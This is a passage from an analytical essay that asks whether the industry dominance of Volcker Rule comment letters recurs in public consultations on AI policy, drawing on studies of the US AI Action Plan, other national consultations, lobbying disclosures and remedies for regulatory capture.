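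However, letters are an uneven measure of public concern. *Public Pressure*, a study of mass-comment campaigns, finds that they concentrate on the small portion of policies that the organising groups focus on. A rule that attracts no letters may matter just as much to the public. Angry letters also do not settle technical questions. Claypool and Naylor quote a second-round letter from a woman who had worked at Goldman Sachs for 12 years. She wanted a rule with no loopholes at all, but this did not help regulators define market making.

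The defense of industry participation is weakest when officials hear from only one side. A bank can accurately report what a trading limit would cost it while nobody estimates the losses the limit might prevent. Regulators may then receive only true statements and still get a misleading picture. In 2012 SIFMA warned that the draft rule would make markets less liquid and raise costs for investors. That may have been right, but officials also needed someone to ask how much of the threatened trading served customers. Occupy the SEC asked this after months of work by people with industry experience, but few rules attract such critics.

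One-sided information probably does the most harm at the start of a rulemaking. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months turning a company's design and operating practices into a draft regulation. The company gave the 300-page draft to the EPA before the agency had really begun work on the rule, and the official said it had "a tremendous impact". Even if everything in the draft was correct, it made the company's existing practices the starting point for the rule.

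Critics who get involved only after the proposal have a harder task, because the "logical outgrowth" test discourages major changes and it is usually easier to delete a requirement at that stage than to add one. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the burden of a second comment period may help explain why the EPA turned down more of the requests to strengthen its rules than of those to weaken them. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* adds that courts make agencies answer detailed comments, which mostly come from regulated firms.

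## How far AI consultations show the same pattern

Krawiec's findings about the Volcker Rule suggest a warning for governments that consult the public on AI. As an argument, it has four premises:

- Individuals send most of the comments, but industry supplies most of the detail.
- Companies largely agree on what they want.
- Officials meet industry in private much more often than they meet anyone else.
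- The government's decision follows industry's wishes.

If all four hold, counting comments probably understates AI companies' influence over policy. Krawiec had evidence for the first three.

The closest AI counterpart to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2010 call for comments is the request for information that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued in February 2025 to help it write an AI Action Plan. The council was preparing for binding rules, whereas the Action Plan has no legal force, so companies had less reason to send OSTP long legal arguments about definitions. President Trump did sign three executive orders alongside the plan that bind agencies.

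### Who comments, and who supplies the detail

The White House (2025) said the volume of replies reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort all 10,068 published comments. They counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They discarded the other 485, including one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!", as unserious, off-topic or too vague.

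"Civil society" has an unusually broad meaning here. It covers private individuals, universities and governments, but also companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan and PepsiCo, and every trade association, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance, which lobby for companies. If Krawiec had sorted her letters this way, at least 26 of her 60 industry letters would have counted as civil society because they came from trade groups.

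The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 comments from organisations, including nonprofits, academics and local governments. Based on the two counts, industry's share was roughly 3% to 7%, close to its 4.4% share of the letters Krawiec coded.

The council's 8,000 letters were mostly copies of one text. NITRD, the federal research office that posted the AI comments, says it removed duplicates first, so the AI comments probably include many more separately written letters. Even so, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented raised the risk that companies infringe copyright when they train AI models, according to the IAPP. Carvão and colleagues describe 463 comments whose writers made no detailed recommendations but strongly opposed the current direction of AI, often calling the use of creative work theft.

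Other consultations drew a different mix of people. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of them. In the American one, a Commerce Department agency asked in 2024 about AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Its notice had 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* covers a larger consultation, held in 2025 to inform a national AI strategy. The table gives each group's percentage of the responses, some calculated from the published counts.

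| Consultation | Responses | Individuals | Firms and trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 447 published | 36% | 30% |
| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | 73 | 1% | 25%, including unions |
| US, open model weights, 2024 | 326 | 74% | 12% |
| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | 10,068 | about 92% | roughly 3% to 7% |
| Canada, AI strategy, 2025 | over 11,300 | 83% | no separate figure |

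Individuals sent most of the responses in the United States and Canada, but not in Australia or Colombia. Colombia's science ministry kept its consultation open for about a week and did not attach the draft to its announcement. Academics sent 42 of the 73 responses it received. A short, poorly advertised consultation may attract only people who already follow the subject.

The claim that industry supplies most of the detail is harder to defend. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 US consultations related to AI, including proposed rules and requests for information. They dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. After they also removed campaign letters and unreadable files, 2,664 comments remained. Businesses sent 709 of these, more than any other group. The filtering removed most of the comments, so the study compares only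 people and organisations that wrote substantial ones.

In submissions of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Unlike Carvão's team, Tran and colleagues count individuals and trade associations separately. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses and over three times as many legal sources, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to their associations, as banks did with SIFMA. Counting firms and associations together would narrow the gap with universities and civil society organisations.

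Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This is the best evidence against applying the Volcker pattern to AI, but comparing comments at equal length removes the differences in volume on which information capture depends. A company that sends 50 pages gives officials more to read than a charity that sends five, even if the charity cites more sources per page.

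Citations are also a poor measure of technical detail. A company can explain how its model fails, or what a safety test would cost, without citing anything, and officials may have no other source for those facts. The researchers did not examine what each citation was for or whether officials used it. Their results do show that universities and civil society organisations, which sent few letters in the first Volcker round, bring substantial evidence to AI consultations.

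### How united the industry is

Banks, insurers and hedge funds nearly all wanted a weaker Volcker Rule, but AI companies disagree with each other more openly. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of the Action Plan responses closely and found that OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mainly wanted to move fast and avoid regulation. Microsoft and IBM put more weight on public trust and supported regulation aimed at the riskiest uses. Anthropic went further and said the government should require developers to test their models if there was evidence of critical national security risks.

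The companies also disagreed about open models. Meta, which releases model weights, argued that export controls on them would weaken the United States and help China. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain weights. IBM supported open models, arguing that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect.

Despite these disputes, the submissions had much in common. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several venture capital firms asked for federal preemption, a national policy that would override state AI laws. Just Security, a law and policy site, also lists preemption among the points of agreement in the submissions it reviewed. True Ventures, an investment firm, called state requirements to assess the effects of algorithms a "gut punch to startups". Most technology companies also preferred voluntary standards to binding ones.

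The AI industry is therefore more divided than finance was, but its members mostly disagree about which light rules to have. If lobbying works best when groups agree, as Nelson and Yackee found, AI companies should have more success lobbying on preemption, which they agree on, than on rules for open models.

Copyright could divide businesses more deeply, because companies that own books or news articles have reason to oppose companies that want to train AI on them without paying. According to the IAPP, numerous organisations raised the issue, as did individuals.

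### What is known about private access

Carvão's team, the IAPP and Tran and colleagues all worked from written comments, which cannot show who met officials. Counting meetings as Krawiec did requires records that name the visitors. Aaronson and Moreno found that the Australian government had released no details of who attended its consultation events. The events included three roundtables with ministers, which 64 people attended, and an online town hall with 345 participants. The published submissions don't show whether the roundtables were balanced or full of company representatives.

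US lobbying disclosures give some indirect evidence. Public Citizen, which helped organise the Volcker form letters, analysed the 2025 filings and found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, or 26% of the total, had worked on AI issues (Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Of the 100 organisations that hired the most AI lobbyists, 91 were corporations or corporate trade groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

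The 91 in 100 figure does not measure the same thing as Krawiec's 93%. It comes from a list of the biggest employers of lobbyists, which favours organisations with money and leaves out smaller groups that may also have met officials. Lobbying disclosures record who hired a lobbyist and on what subject, but not how often the lobbyist met the people drafting a policy. They therefore suggest that unequal access is likely but don't measure it. The article's growth figures are less reliable, because it gives the increase between 2022 and 2025 as both 168% and 265%.

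In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, private meetings and officials' moves into industry jobs, and found 249 instances. They chose 25 of the articles from a collection that the team's experts had gathered, partly because it dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around three international AI summits.

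The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. Reporters can also miss a private meeting, while a copyright lawsuit is easy to cover, so the most common mechanisms in the news may not be the most common in practice.

Two people read each article, and before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. The list of mechanisms also includes exaggerating what AI can do and complaining of unfair rules. A company can do both without changing any regulation, so an example of either would not by itself meet Carpenter's standard for capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

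Birhane and colleagues also point to decisions in Europe, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. They cite a critique saying that each draft, written with industry participation, was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. The drafts show what changed, but not whose requests caused the changes.

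The European Commission also took up industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the law had fully taken effect, according to the same paper. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The British government delayed a planned AI bill. To link any of these decisions to private access, researchers would need records of who met the officials and what they asked for.

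In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues examined capture in US AI policy by interviewing policy experts. Such interviews can uncover some ways of gaining influence that public records miss, but they depend on what the experts have seen and cannot replace a count of meetings.

### Did the Action Plan follow industry's wishes?

OSTP published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the Plan's topics with those in the comments, using software that finds groups of words that often occur together. It found that the Plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and AI development. Individuals had written more about how AI affects people's lives, and the Plan reflected those concerns less.

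This fits the idea that industry got its way, but two documents can discuss the same topic and take different positions. Anthropic and Meta both wrote about export controls but wanted different things, so a plan that discussed export controls would match both letters on topic, whichever side it took.

The IAPP compared the Plan with what organisations had requested. The Plan took up their calls for AI education, more energy for data centers, and cooperation between government and business. It did not mention copyright, propose a national privacy law or set limits on high-risk uses of AI. Individuals clearly lost on copyright. But many organisations had asked for a privacy law, and even some that shared the administration's enthusiasm for AI saw a need for guardrails, so the Plan did not give industry everything it asked for.

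The administration may also have favored rapid AI development before the companies wrote in support of it. In January 2025, before the consultation opened, President Trump signed an executive order that revoked his predecessor's AI policy and set the goal "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". OSTP then asked how to achieve that goal. The IAPP also found that several priorities, such as action against "woke AI", came mostly from the administration rather than the comments.

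This rival explanation accounts well for the Plan's overall direction. It also fits the Plan's omission of copyright, since Trump said when he announced the Plan that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. But it does not rule out earlier industry influence. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues. If donors or advisers had already shaped the administration's views, industry had influence, but not through the consultation.

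Federal preemption of state AI laws is a better place to look for an effect of the comments. The policy statement in the January order did not mention state laws. Technology companies asked for preemption in their comments, which were due by 15 March. By July the White House had backed an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to suspend state AI regulation, and the Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money. The IAPP lists this among the Plan's departures from the comments, which is odd given how many companies had asked for preemption. The sequence is consistent with the comments having influenced officials, but without an earlier draft or records of the discussions, we can't rule out that officials reached the same view on their own.

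It is easier to see what some other governments did with comments, though the results are not always encouraging. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after its consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft and no marked changes. Australia published a response that linked particular suggestions to planned measures, including a temporary expert group on AI. In it, the government answered points from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments they studied was responsive. That seems too harsh on Australia, since readers could at least check what its government had done with some of the advice.

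### Proposed remedies

Several proposals would help individuals contribute substance as well as a large number of comments. Aaronson and Moreno want governments to advertise consultations widely, explain the issues in plain language, hold regular online town halls and make special efforts to reach underrepresented groups. A musician who learns what training data is and what the government could require companies to disclose about it can send a more useful comment than one who only says that AI is theft. But better explanations would not give the musician the time or staff that a large company has.

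Software can help officials deal with the volume of comments. The IFP, a think tank, built a searchable database of the recommendations in the Action Plan comments, so that a good idea from a small group is easier to find. Canada used language models to sort more than 64,600 answers, and people checked the results. However, its summary did not include the number of respondents who held each view, and the minister's office did not tell BetaKit how it had weighted the responses. BetaKit then searched the answers for keywords and found language about the harms of AI in 34.6% of entries and about its economic benefits in 35.6%. If officials publish such counts, readers can check whether the summary represents the responses fairly.

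None of these proposals deals with companies' agreement on light regulation. Officials could instead seek out businesses with opposing interests, such as publishers and firms that buy AI systems and are harmed when they fail. This would matter most at the start, when the government is deciding which questions to ask. Canada also appointed a task force of 26 experts from industry and academia, and human rights groups complained that it leaned toward industry. A more mixed membership would have brought some of the disagreement into the task force's discussions.

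Birhane and colleagues address private access with proposals drawn from tobacco control, including binding rules for contact between government and industry and stronger protection against conflicts of interest. They also call for more support for civil society groups that advise on regulation, which would help them attend meetings as well as write letters.

Governments could show whether comments affected a decision by publishing a response like Australia's, together with the drafts from before and after the consultation. They could also publish meeting logs that name each visitor and summarise what they asked for. US agencies could do this without a new law, as several financial regulators did in 2010.
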